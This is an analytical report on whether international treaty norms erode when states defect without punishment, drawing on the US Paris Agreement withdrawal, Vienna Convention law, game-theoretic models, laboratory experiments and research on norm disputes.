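# Does unpunished defection from international agreements erode their norms?

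## What counts as defection, punishment and erosion

On 27 January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting global warming, for the second time. Climate groups and human rights advocates protested, according to The Independent's *US officially withdraws from Paris Agreement setting ‘disturbing precedent’*, but protest does a government little harm. The question is whether the rule weakens for everyone else when a state breaks, leaves or ignores an international agreement and faces few consequences.

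A treaty is a written agreement between states, and it binds only those that have formally consented to it. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) put the number in force at about 3,000 with many parties and 27,000 between two. Most have no strong outside enforcement, so the consequences of a violation depend mainly on the other parties. Many treaties also have an associated norm, a shared expectation about how states ought to behave. The norm may be older than the treaty and may outlive it, and states that never signed may follow it. A regime is the set of rules, norms and bodies that govern one subject.

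In this report, erosion means a loss of norm strength among actors other than the defector. The definition excludes the defector because its conduct is the suspected cause, and treating that conduct as the effect too would make every defection count as erosion.

### Breach, lawful exit and staying outside

Defection is conduct that an agreement forbids or is meant to prevent. The defector's legal position can vary a good deal. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules that govern it (English text in FCDO, 1980).

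A *breach* is defection by a state that the agreement binds at the time. Article 60 governs serious breaches, which it calls material. A party commits one if it repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit, or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the injured one may end or suspend it. If it has more, the other parties may unanimously agree to suspend or end it, either towards the offender or altogether. A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty towards the offender on its own. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any party other than the offender may suspend the treaty for itself. This last rule would most obviously apply to an arms limit among several rivals, because a state cannot disarm towards some of them while rearming towards another.

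These remedies do not apply to provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so a government may not torture prisoners because its enemy does. Injured states also do not have to use Article 60. Under Article 45, an injured state that knows of a breach and by its conduct accepts that the treaty remains in force loses the right to invoke that breach to leave the treaty. An unanswered breach therefore leaves the treaty legally in force.

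*Lawful exit* is withdrawal under the agreement's own terms, and the American departures from climate agreements are clear examples. Under the Paris Agreement's exit clause, quoted in the depositary notice (United Nations, *Paris Agreement*, 2025), a party may give written notice once the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice is received. The United States rejoined in early 2021, gave notice on 27 January 2025 and was out on 27 January 2026. It then gave notice that it was leaving the parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and until then the convention still binds the United States. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement,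 so the second departure would complicate any return.

A state that gives notice of withdrawal must still perform fully until the withdrawal takes effect, so anything it does during the notice year is the conduct of a party. Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026) reported that the United States stayed away from the COP30 climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, two months before its withdrawal took effect. The United States was therefore responsible for its absence as a party, whether or not the absence broke any duty. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must then give at least twelve months' notice. Leaving a treaty also does not cancel a state's duties under other law.

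A government defects from a treaty when it does what the treaty was meant to prevent. Withdrawal alone doesn't count, since a government could leave the Paris Agreement and keep cutting emissions. The reasons a government gives may matter as much as the act. E&E News' *So long, Paris* (2026) quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that the agreement had "undermined American values and priorities". The spokesperson was attacking the rule itself, and other governments could use the same argument. A plea of temporary hardship would have been less useful to them.

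A *non-party*, or third state, is a state that never joined the treaty. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The legal commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute. A non-party can accept an obligation in writing, and a treaty rule can come to bind it as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice. Iran, Libya and Yemen are non-parties to the Paris Agreement. The United States was a non-party to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, President Clinton signed it, the Senate opposed ratification and his successor rejected it.

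A state that never joined a treaty breaks no promise by doing what it forbids, so nobody can invoke Article 60 against it. Observers learn from a breach that a promise was less reliable than it seemed, from an exit that it was revocable, and from an outsider's conduct only that the rule does not bind every state. A rival that fears being overtaken may not care whether a state broke the treaty, left it or never joined, because the missiles or emissions are the same.

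### From silence to force

Other states can respond to defection by saying nothing or by condemning it. They can also withdraw privileges, such as a vote, a committee seat or access to a fund, suspend their own obligations to the defector, cut unrelated trade or aid, or use force. Punishment here means a material loss that others impose on the defector because of the defection, so silence and condemnation do not count.

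In UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, responded to the American plan to leave the climate convention by predicting that wildfires, floods and storms would damage the American economy. No government was going to inflict that damage, so his statement combined condemnation with a forecast. Lost privileges need to be classified with the same care, because a state that withdraws gives up its rights along with its duties, and the other parties have taken nothing from it.

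The words "because of the defection" matter because states can also be penalized for keeping a treaty. Between 2002 and 2006 the United States pressed other countries to promise never to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and it threatened some with the loss of military aid. Signing conflicted with the duties of the court's members. Simmons reports a study by Judith Kelley in which three of the four governments examined closely refused despite the risk of being penalized, citing their earlier legal obligations.

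Reciprocal suspension is hard to classify because it can look like erosion. If one state breaks a trade rule and its neighbour stops applying the rule to it, a simple count of violators rises from one to two. James Morrow found that states were more likely to answer violations of the laws of war in kind when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, which suggests that some of the second violations were enforcement. To distinguish enforcement from erosion, an observer has to check whether the neighbour still applies the rule to everyone else and whether it says it will resume once the offender does.

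Some penalties for defection are hard to see. Douglas Gibler, whose work Simmons also reviews, found that governments which broke alliances were much less likely to form new ones for the rest of their terms, though nobody had announced a penalty. Calling a defection "unpunished" is therefore always a judgement about visible penalties, and the defector may be suffering losses that no list of sanctions records.

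### How to tell whether a norm has weakened

Scholars don't agree on how to measure norm strength. *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021) criticizes the field's inconsistent terms and proposes defining strength as the extent of collective expectations, measured by how widely international actors endorse a norm and how far they have built it into institutions. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a survey of the field, adds compliance and implementation, and notes that different measures have often led to competing conclusions. In practice, studies often use four kinds of evidence.

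The first is the conduct of third parties. This seems the most solid, but Simmons (1998) explains in *Compliance with International Agreements* that compliance rates are suspect because nobody knows the denominator. A state that does not invade its neighbour today has complied, but it is unclear how many times to count that. Conduct is also rarely clear compliance or clear violation, since governments delay, act ambiguously on purpose, or try to comply and fall short. One way to avoid the counting problem is to ask whether a particular challenge to a norm spread, as *Contestation from Within* (2024) does for two cases. African governments' opposition to the duty to prosecute international crimes hardened and spread, while American challenges to the torture ban did not spread in the same way.

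Two further kinds of evidence are what states say and how they react to violations. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, consider both alongside states' conduct. On their account, a norm is stable while states still call breaches violations and compliance stays fairly high. It is eroding when breaches have become widespread and nobody calls them violations any more. A single breach can strengthen a norm if the offender claims an exception or others condemn the breach. They also distinguish application disputes, about whether a norm covers a given case, from validity disputes, about whether it should bind anyone.

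The last type of evidence is legal and institutional change: new members, amendments, budgets, inspectors and courts. In *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, Simmons and Jo propose looking beyond governments to publics, rebel groups and campaigners. They took this approach to international criminal law and judged its core norms robust but their practical application less so.

A hypothetical treaty shows how such splits arise. Ten states agree to keep their fishing fleets off a reef, and they pay for inspectors. In the third year one of the states, Arland, sends in trawlers and keeps sending them. The other nine protest but do nothing else.

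| Evidence | Year 3 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct of the other nine | All keep out | Eight keep out, one fishes |
| What the nine say | All endorse the ban | All endorse it; the one that fishes claims its nets are exempt |
| Reactions to Arland's trawlers | Nine protests | Two protests |
| Law and institutions | One protected reef, ten inspectors | Two protected reefs, four inspectors |

Whether the norm looks healthy depends on what an analyst measures. Compliance is 89 per cent, which suggests a healthy norm. Speeches suggest this more strongly, because the new offender disputes only whether the ban covers its nets. Reactions to violations suggest the opposite, because hardly anybody defends the norm any longer. The legal record supports either view, because the ban is wider but fewer people check compliance with it.

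By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, the reef norm has not eroded, because violations are still rare, but one of the two warning signs is present. Seven governments have stopped protesting, and what this means for the norm depends on why. They may have come to approve of the trawling, decided that protest was useless, or grown tired of protesting to Arland every year. Their response to a new offender would help show which. If they protest loudly when someone else trawls, the norm was stronger than their silence suggested.

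### Why the cause is hard to establish

Even if the evidence agreed that the reef norm had clearly weakened, it would still be unclear whether the lack of punishment was the cause, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if the nine had closed their markets to Arland's fish.

The Paris withdrawals have the same gap. The United States has left twice and no other country has followed. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) notes that even Argentina stayed in, though its president, Javier Milei, is ideologically close to Donald Trump. This is decent evidence against a wave of withdrawals, but much weaker evidence about erosion, because a government can remain in a treaty and do less under it. Nobody can observe what other countries would have pledged if the United States had stayed, or if they had punished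 it for leaving.

Governments choose whom to punish, so comparing punished with unpunished defections can misstate the effect of punishment. If they save sanctions for the gravest violations, punished cases will show more erosion afterwards, and punishment will look useless or harmful. If they prefer weak targets, whose example few states would have followed anyway, punishment will look more effective than it is. Compliance rates for international tribunals' rulings have a related bias. Simmons cites an estimate that states comply with about 90 per cent of the decisions of World Trade Organization panels, but she warned in an earlier review that the governments most likely to submit to a ruling are those already willing to make concessions.

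The same difficulty arises earlier, when states design a treaty. Virginia Page Fortna found that peace lasts longer under agreements with demilitarised zones, joint monitoring and outside guarantees. Simmons asks whether these clauses cause the longer peace, since governments probably write strong agreements when they badly want the fighting to stop. Likewise, a treaty with tough penalties may have few violations because its parties meant to comply from the start.

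Several defections in a row may also share a cause. If the price of reef fish doubles in year nine and three more fleets appear, the price is a better explanation than imitation of Arland. Brett Leeds and Burcu Savun found that violation of military alliances was more than twice as likely after a marked shift in a member's power, a change in its domestic institutions or a new alliance with an outsider. A shift in the balance of power can affect many alliances at once, and the resulting breaches would look contagious even though none caused another. A single government can also produce a cluster of defections. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). Those exits all came from one policy, so they are not 66 separate signs that international rules are weakening.

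The choice of cases is another source of bias. Scholars study treaties that survive, which have secretariats, archives and annual meetings. Agreements that collapsed early, or that everyone stopped mentioning, leave fewer records, so the literature probably makes norms look more durable than they are. In 2013 Deitelhoff and Zimmermann could cite only a few studies of norm erosion, including one that treated the norm against mercenaries as already dead. The alliance data help because they include failures. Over two centuries, about 34 per cent of alliances ended in opportunistic violation. Simmons considers that a fairly good record given the stakes, but asks what it should be compared with.

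## Why cooperation might depend on punishment

The case for punishment rests largely on theory, because nobody can rerun the withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement with sanctions attached. Most versions start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat than if neither does. Two rivals that agree to limit their missiles may be in this position, and if they had to choose only once, both would exceed the limit.

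In the 1980s political scientists argued that repetition changes the outcome. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) explained how players who expect to meet again can deter cheating by answering it in kind. Robert Keohane applied the idea to international institutions in *After Hegemony* (1984). As Dai (2002) summarizes his argument in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, institutions link issues, so that states deal with each other repeatedly, and provide information about who complies. Other states can then respond in kind or think worse of the cheat. On this institutionalist account, a treaty can hold without a world police force, provided that other states notice a defection and penalize it later.

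### How likely punishment has to be

Suppose that two states decide every year whether to comply with an agreement. Whether they do depends on five quantities:

- R is what each state gets in a year when both comply.
- T, the temptation, is what a state gets in a year when it defects and the other complies.
- P is what each state gets in a year when both defect. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P.
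- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 next year is worth today. A patient state has a δ close to 1.
- q is the probability that the other state answers a defection by ending cooperation for good. Otherwise it ignores the defection and both go back to complying.

A state that always complies gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that defects gets T this year. From next year it gets P every year with probability q, or R every year with probability 1 − q. Complying is at least as good if

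R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R), and therefore

q ≥ [(T − R)/(R − P)] × [(1 − δ)/δ].

T − R is the one-year gain from defecting, and R − P is the yearly loss once cooperation has ended. The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat every year until someone reacts, because it faces the same choice again after each ignored defection.

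With R = 3 and P = 1, the lowest sufficient values of q are:

| Temptation | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |
| T = 9 | 0.16 | 0.75 | none is enough |

To deter defection when δ = 0.8, punishment has to follow at least one defection in four if T is 5, and three in four if T is 9. A government that expects to lose office next year may have a much lower δ, and then even certain punishment may not deter it.

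The probability q is the chance that a defection is both detected and met with a response. If inspectors catch half of all defections and the victims respond to half of those, q is 0.25. Treaties differ widely in how they detect defection. Dai contrasts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has routine and special inspections, with most human rights treaties, whose organizations rarely do more than collect governments' reports on themselves.

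States don't know q, so they have to estimate it from what happens to others. Suppose eight of ten past defections were punished, and governments estimate q at 0.8. If the next defection goes unpunished, the estimate falls to 8/11, or 0.73, which is too low to deter a state with T = 9 and δ = 0.8. An equally patient state with T = 5 would keep complying until 23 defections in a row had gone unpunished. Real governments don't keep such a count, but the example suggests that unpunished defection should do the most damage where the temptation to defect is large. It should also matter who defected, because a small state learns little about its own chances of being punished when others let a superpower defect.

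### Why good compliance may mean easy promises

States comply with most treaties most of the time, although few treaties have much enforcement. The managerial school, which includes Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that punishment matters little and that most violations come from unclear rules or weak administration. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) suspected a selection effect. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras play no more wrong notes after losing most of their rehearsals, but doesn't notice that they now choose easier pieces. States may similarly sign mostly treaties that they would have kept anyway.

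On this view, the punishment a treaty needs depends on its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. With δ at 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a violation brings two periods of suspended cooperation. Larger cuts need longer suspensions, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Even permanent suspension can't support a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the relationship runs in the same direction as in the move from T = 5 to T = 9 above.

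American arms control since 1945 gives Downs and colleagues some support. The first SALT agreement froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, and SALT II allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The INF treaty and START are harder to reconcile with their argument. The INF treaty eliminated a class of missiles in Europe and START cut warheads by 40 per cent, yet neither had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that no longer existed. That is not very convincing for the INF treaty, which the superpowers signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A better reply may be that either side could have rebuilt its missiles if the other cheated. Dai credits the same article with showing that the expectation of such a response helped sustain Soviet-American agreements,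 even though their texts did not provide for one.

The argument fits trade more easily. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorized formal sanctions only once. When governments negotiated deeper commitments in the Uruguay Round, they also created the World Trade Organization, where retaliation goes ahead unless every member votes to stop it. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper commitments without this change.

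They also reinterpret a success that the managerial school had claimed. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. This is good evidence that the design of the rule mattered, but weaker evidence for punishment alone, because a missing tank is also much easier to detect than a discharge in mid-ocean.

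Depth is hard to measure because it depends on what states would have done without the agreement, and Downs and colleagues call their estimates crude. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution together. Still, if they are right about selection, an unpunished defection from a shallow agreement is a poor test of whether norms erode, because the other parties had little to gain by defecting too. That may be one reason no other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, which lets each government set its own target.

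### How one defection can become ten

In a treaty with many members, governments also watch what the rest of the group does. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how individual choices build on each other in this way. In their models, each member has a threshold, which for a treaty is the number of other states that must defect before that member does too.

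Suppose each of ten states defects once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 defects whatever the others do, which is enough for the state with threshold 1 to defect. Those two defections are enough for the state with threshold 2, and the process continues until nobody complies. If the second state's threshold were 2 instead, the first state would still defect, but the other nine would go on complying because each would need at least two others to defect first.

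The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A survey of the ten governments would barely show the difference, yet the agreement collapses in one group and loses only one member in the other. It is therefore risky to infer the strength of a norm from the outcome. A regime may have survived one defection only because no other government happened to be ready to defect after just one.

Punishment could stop the process even if it never brings the first defector back. If seeing the penalty raised every other state's threshold by one in the original group, those thresholds would run from 2 to 10, and no other state would defect. Silence could have the opposite effect. If it lowered the thresholds of the nine compliant states in the second group by one, that agreement would collapse too.

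Reciprocity should affect where thresholds lie. A state that has agreed to limit its missiles becomes less safe with every rival that cheats, so it may tolerate very few defectors. A government that refrains from torture loses much less when its neighbours practise it. The simple model also counts every state equally, but a defection by a large emitter or a nuclear power probably matters more than one by a small state.

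The main weakness of threshold models is that nobody can observe the thresholds in advance, and afterwards it's easy to pick numbers that fit. Katharina Luckner and Veronika Fikfak used one to study how states imitate each other in obeying the European Court of Human Rights. *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium* (Dothan, Kovac and Spruk, 2026) reports that Luckner and Fikfak's network of states often tended towards non-compliance, and that compliance rates settled early and then changed little. If real regimes behave like this, reactions to the first few defections matter much more than reactions to later ones.

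### Punishment in the laboratory

In an experiment, unlike in history, the same group can play with and without punishment. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, divided 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common project. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member, for a total of 1.6. The contributor got back only 0.4 of the token she gave, so a purely selfish player would contribute nothing.

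The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds they saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. One penalty point cost the punisher 1 token and took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for the round. Ten points cost 30 tokens. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others met a new random group in each round. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

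| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of the students in fixed groups contributed everything they had, while in the last round without it, 53 per cent of the same students contributed nothing. Contributions also jumped as soon as punishment became possible, whichever version came first, which suggests that the threat itself caused much of the increase.

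Students in changing groups had almost no chance of benefiting later from the punishment they paid for, but they punished anyway. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders. Without punishment, contributions can decline even with few selfish players. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others, which pulls the average down.

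These results are weak evidence about states. The students had equal resources and an equal power to punish, whereas few governments can hurt the United States or China as much as those countries can hurt them. Students who lost tokens never learned who had punished them, so they couldn't take revenge on that person. The stakes were also small, since students earned about $34 each. An angry government has to get a sanction past ministries, parliaments and exporters, and it may fail. Everyone in the punishment rounds also saw exactly what the others had contributed, whereas no inspectorate can measure compliance that exactly. The experiments show that cooperation among willing people can decay without punishment and that a credible threat can stop the decay, but they don't show whether governments will make such a threat.

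### Whether the damage spreads to other agreements

An unpunished defection might also weaken agreements on other subjects, and the main argument for this is about reputation. In *How International Law Works* (2008), which Dothan and colleagues summarize, the legal scholar Andrew Guzman treats a state's record as a signal of how much it values the future, which is δ in the condition above. A state that keeps a promise against its short-term interest appears to have a higher δ than one that breaks it. If a state is about equally patient on every subject, partners who see it break a trade agreement should also trust it less on arms agreements.

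This kind of loss, like the one Gibler found among alliance-breakers, falls on the defector. The norm erodes only if the defection also changes what other states do or expect from each other.

Brunk (2017), in *Does International Law Have a "Broken Windows" Problem?*, takes that further step. Her title refers to the theory that visible disorder in a neighbourhood invites more serious crime. States have brought a wide range of human rights into international law and routinely violate many of them. Brunk argues that this may signal that nobody is in charge. If states come to expect each other to break promises, every new treaty needs more monitoring, and some are no longer worth negotiating. She wants human rights law to be better enforced but thinks a truly effective system is unlikely, so she suggests considering ways to protect human rights that don't rely on binding international law.

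Brunk calls the analogy very imperfect, and her case rests on theories of compliance, not on measured effects. She also grants that it depends on reputations carrying over, at least partly, from one issue to another. There are good reasons to think they often don't. A government that breaks a fishing limit may be impatient in general (a low δ), or it may have a powerful fishing lobby (an unusually high T on that issue). Its creditors should worry only if it's impatient. The better states understand each other's domestic politics, the less they should generalize from a single broken promise.

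Dothan and colleagues tried to measure how non-compliance spreads. They identified 188 UN resolutions on violations of international law between 1946 and 2023, though their main regressions cover 75. They compared how countries voted with how closely their governance resembled the violator's, using measures such as the rule of law and the degree of democracy. The more a country's governance differed from the violator's, the more likely it was to vote for the resolution. In their linear models, each unit of difference on their scale raised that probability by roughly 2 to 4.5 percentage points. In a separate comparison of regime types, the relationship appeared among democracies but not among other states.

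They interpret this as evidence that violations are contagious among similar states, but the data don't show that. How a government votes doesn't establish whether it will follow the rule. It can vote to condemn an invasion and break the same rule later, or abstain to please an ally and keep the rule itself. Similar states also tend to have the same friends, so they may vote alike without imitating the violator. The regressions don't separate violations that other states punished from those they ignored, which is the comparison that matters here. Some of the larger estimates use a compliance score that seems to include governance distance already, so part of that association may come from how the score is calculated. A better test would follow what states do after others break a rule, as Jeffrey Kaplow has done for nuclear non-proliferation.

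### Why states let defections pass

In the repeated game, a state that punishes a defector by ending cooperation also hurts itself. With the numbers used above, its own payoff falls from 3 to 1 per year. Once the defection has happened, it may well prefer to forgive, and the threat of punishment does little to deter a state that expects to be forgiven.

With more states, each would prefer that another do the punishing. Suppose one of Arland's neighbours could end the trawling on the reef by closing its market to Arland's fish. This would cost the neighbour $6 million a year, and a recovering reef would be worth $2 million a year to each of the nine compliant states, including the neighbour. Together they would gain $18 million, but the neighbour would lose $4 million on balance, so it protests and leaves its market open. The nine could share the cost, but then they would need a second agreement,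 which each would also be tempted to break.

Some penalties also hurt the wrong states. Ronald Mitchell, whom Downs and colleagues quote, points out that a state that retaliates by breaking the same rule may hurt those who have complied without hurting the violator enough to change its behaviour. A country that pollutes the sea in retaliation, for example, can't confine the damage to the violator's waters. Sanctions on unrelated trade are easier to aim, but they hurt the punishing state's own firms. If it imposes an arms embargo, its weapons makers lose customers, and the target may turn to another supplier.

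Governments may also keep penalties low on purpose. Downs and colleagues suggest that trade ministers know they will sometimes face irresistible pressure to protect an industry, so they prefer penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat in an emergency. If so, the parties accepted some unpunished defections when they made the agreement, and needn't conclude from them that it is failing.

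Public opinion also constrains governments, though less than they sometimes claim. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, ran survey experiments on seven real disputes. Swedes, Finns and Hungarians answered questions about sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. Swedes and Finns also considered Turkey's demands for letting their countries into NATO, and respondents across the EU considered British and Swiss requests for exceptions to single-market rules. Some respondents read about the drawbacks of a tough response, such as higher energy prices, some read that giving way might encourage more of the same behaviour, some read both, and a control group read neither.

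Reading only about the costs made people more willing to accommodate the other state, but adding the risk of encouragement cancelled the effect. People who read only about that risk responded much like the control group, and Walter infers that most people already had it in mind. This seems plausible, since respondents in six of the seven cases leaned towards a firm response before anyone prompted them. However, the experiments measured opinions about single disputes, whereas a government has to keep its voters' support while the costs continue month after month.

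The effects were also clear only among people who saw the other state's behaviour as uncooperative and harmful. About 93 per cent of Finns held Russia mainly or entirely responsible for the situation in Ukraine, but only 40 per cent of Hungarians did. In the two EU-wide surveys, 22 to 25 per cent of respondents said they would probably or definitely vote to leave the EU. Walter notes that many Eurosceptics wanted concessions to Britain because their own countries might then be able to take a similar path.

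## Why a rule might survive violations that go unpunished

Governments have many reasons to leave a defection unpunished, yet most treaties survive when they do. One explanation is that many violations aren't attempts to cheat, so a mild response to them doesn't encourage cheating. Another is that even a deliberate violation may leave a norm intact if the violator still feels obliged to make excuses for it.

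### Violations that nobody planned

*On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states often break treaties without having decided to. A rule may be so vague that honest officials disagree about what it requires. A government may lack the money, laboratories or trained staff to do what it promised. Some treaties also demand changes that take years, so a state can be in breach while making progress toward compliance. Sanctions do little to fix these problems and may make the lack of money worse. On this managerial account, what should work better than sanctions is clearer rules, technical help and regular reviews that require governments to explain their record.

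Chayes and Chayes also argue that a regime needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, not strict compliance, and that this level depends on what the regime protects. A few late emissions reports, for example, matter much less than a few hidden warheads.

Chayes and Chayes have thin evidence, as they more or less concede. They think nobody can measure how far states comply with treaties in general, so "states usually comply" and "states cheat whenever it benefits them" are both working assumptions. They find the first more plausible and more useful. They also cite Robert Keohane's survey of two centuries of American foreign relations, which found only forty theoretically interesting cases where a commitment had become inconvenient and compliance was seriously in question. But the number would also be small if governments avoided inconvenient commitments. Downs and colleagues reply that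 good compliance may be typical only of undemanding agreements. Chayes and Chayes give an example that fits this reply. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, and the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Still, the managerial account reveals a gap in the repeated game, in which every ignored defection lowers other states' estimate of q, the chance of punishment. If a government misses a deadline because it has no laboratory, and its partners send equipment instead of imposing sanctions, a state considering deliberate cheating learns little about how those partners would treat it. This holds only if observers can tell incapacity from cheating.

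The accused state has good reason to blur the difference. Morse and Pratt (2019), in *Compliance and Contestation*, describe how Sweden sent two asylum seekers to Egypt in December 2001, although treaties forbid sending people to countries where they face a real risk of torture. Egypt tortured both men repeatedly. Sweden told the UN Human Rights Committee that it had obtained assurances and visited the prisoners, and that Egypt had misled it. Kyrgyzstan, which sent asylum seekers to Uzbekistan in 2006, said that its duties to a regional security organization had compelled it. Morse and Pratt expect such excuses, when successful, to create loopholes that other states will exploit. But their case studies of Sweden and Israel examine how governments choose their excuses and don't measure how often other states used the loopholes.

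### When an excuse confirms a rule

Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie argued in 1986 that a violation doesn't refute a norm the way a contrary observation refutes a prediction. A burglary doesn't disprove the rule against burglary, because the rule concerns what people ought to do. Kratochwil and Ruggie suggested studying how a state justifies its conduct and how others receive the justification, which may reveal more about a regime's strength than the conduct alone.

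The International Court of Justice used similar reasoning in the same year, in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had armed the contra rebels and laid mines in Nicaraguan waters, and it claimed to be helping El Salvador and other neighbours defend themselves. The judges had to decide whether customary law prohibited force even though states used it fairly often. They held in paragraph 186 that a customary rule doesn't need perfect conformity, as long as states generally follow it and generally treat departures as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. A state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule, whether or not the exception covers what it did.

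A government that claims self-defence concedes that it needs a reason for using force, and others can check whether that reason is true. The judges rejected the American claim. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance and never paid compensation. On the Court's reasoning, the American plea of self-defence confirmed the ban on force, but it is harder to see how not paying compensation confirmed the duty to obey the Court.

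Taken literally, paragraph 186 would count almost any lie as support for the rule, so there must be some limit on when an excuse confirms it. In the reef example, one state began fishing in year 8 and claimed that its nets were exempt. Suppose the other states accept this, buy the same nets and start fishing too. The fish soon disappear, even though every state still endorses the ban. An excuse can confirm a rule only if the rule, with that excuse accepted, still forbids something states want to do. Other governments must also reject bad excuses at least some of the time. A rule is probably stronger after ten pleas of which they reject nine than after two that they accept.

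The law on self-defence shows how hard this is to judge in practice. When the United States bombed Libya in 1986 after a terrorist attack in Berlin, it claimed self-defence, and 79 states voted for a General Assembly resolution condemning the strikes. When it made a similar claim about Afghanistan in 2001, few governments openly objected. Stimmer (2025), in *Norm Clarification*, treats the 2001 case as one in which states settled on a clearer norm, although she finds that the dispute temporarily weakened the norm. Martínez Esponda (2023), in *Norm-instability as a Strategy in International Lawmaking*, thinks the law is still unsettled, because states, the Security Council and the Court have given different and sometimes contradictory answers on whether self-defence is available against non-state groups at all. If he's right, governments have been appealing to an exception without settled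 limits, and their appeals do little to confirm the rule.

A rule's wording can also survive because it suits everyone to keep using it. Petersohn examined the market for combat services, which has grown since 2013 even though the international norm against mercenaries remains unrevised. In his game-theoretic explanation, violators want the services, and complying states want to avoid both the burden of imposing sanctions and the embarrassment of failing to impose them, so all of them keep up a "compliance façade". Such a façade makes official endorsement poor evidence that the norm still restrains anyone, although concealment may sometimes protect a rule.

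### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid, which helps to separate ordinary excuses from excuses that threaten the norm. Drafters can't foresee every case, so disputes over application are normal, especially when a norm is vague or requires states to act, not just abstain. Settling these disputes often makes the norm more precise. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect a norm to erode when a dispute moves from its application to its validity, or when the dispute is so constant that nobody can say what the norm requires.

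They illustrate this with the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states should act when a government fails to shield its people from mass atrocities. Most of the argument was about when and how to act, and they judge that it strengthened the principle. By contrast, they judge that the ban on commercial whaling weakened as disputes over its application turned into disputes over whether it should exist at all. In 2019, after their paper appeared, Japan lawfully left the whaling commission and resumed commercial whaling.

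In a later and larger comparison, *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff, Lesch and colleagues, 2023) studied the torture ban and the duty to prosecute international crimes, along with two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. It found that norms tend to weaken when challengers dispute the validity of their core claims, and tend to stay robust when the dispute is about how they apply and doesn't become permanent.

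This is useful for predicting trouble, but it doesn't show that the type of argument causes the outcome. Governments choose their arguments, and if a norm is too popular to attack, a violator will say that it doesn't apply. Disputes over application may therefore accompany survival only because the norm was already strong, which is difficult to rule out with six cases. The classification also depends on what an analyst counts as the core of a norm. If the core of the torture ban is that it has no exceptions, then "except in an emergency" is an attack on its validity, even if it sounds modest.

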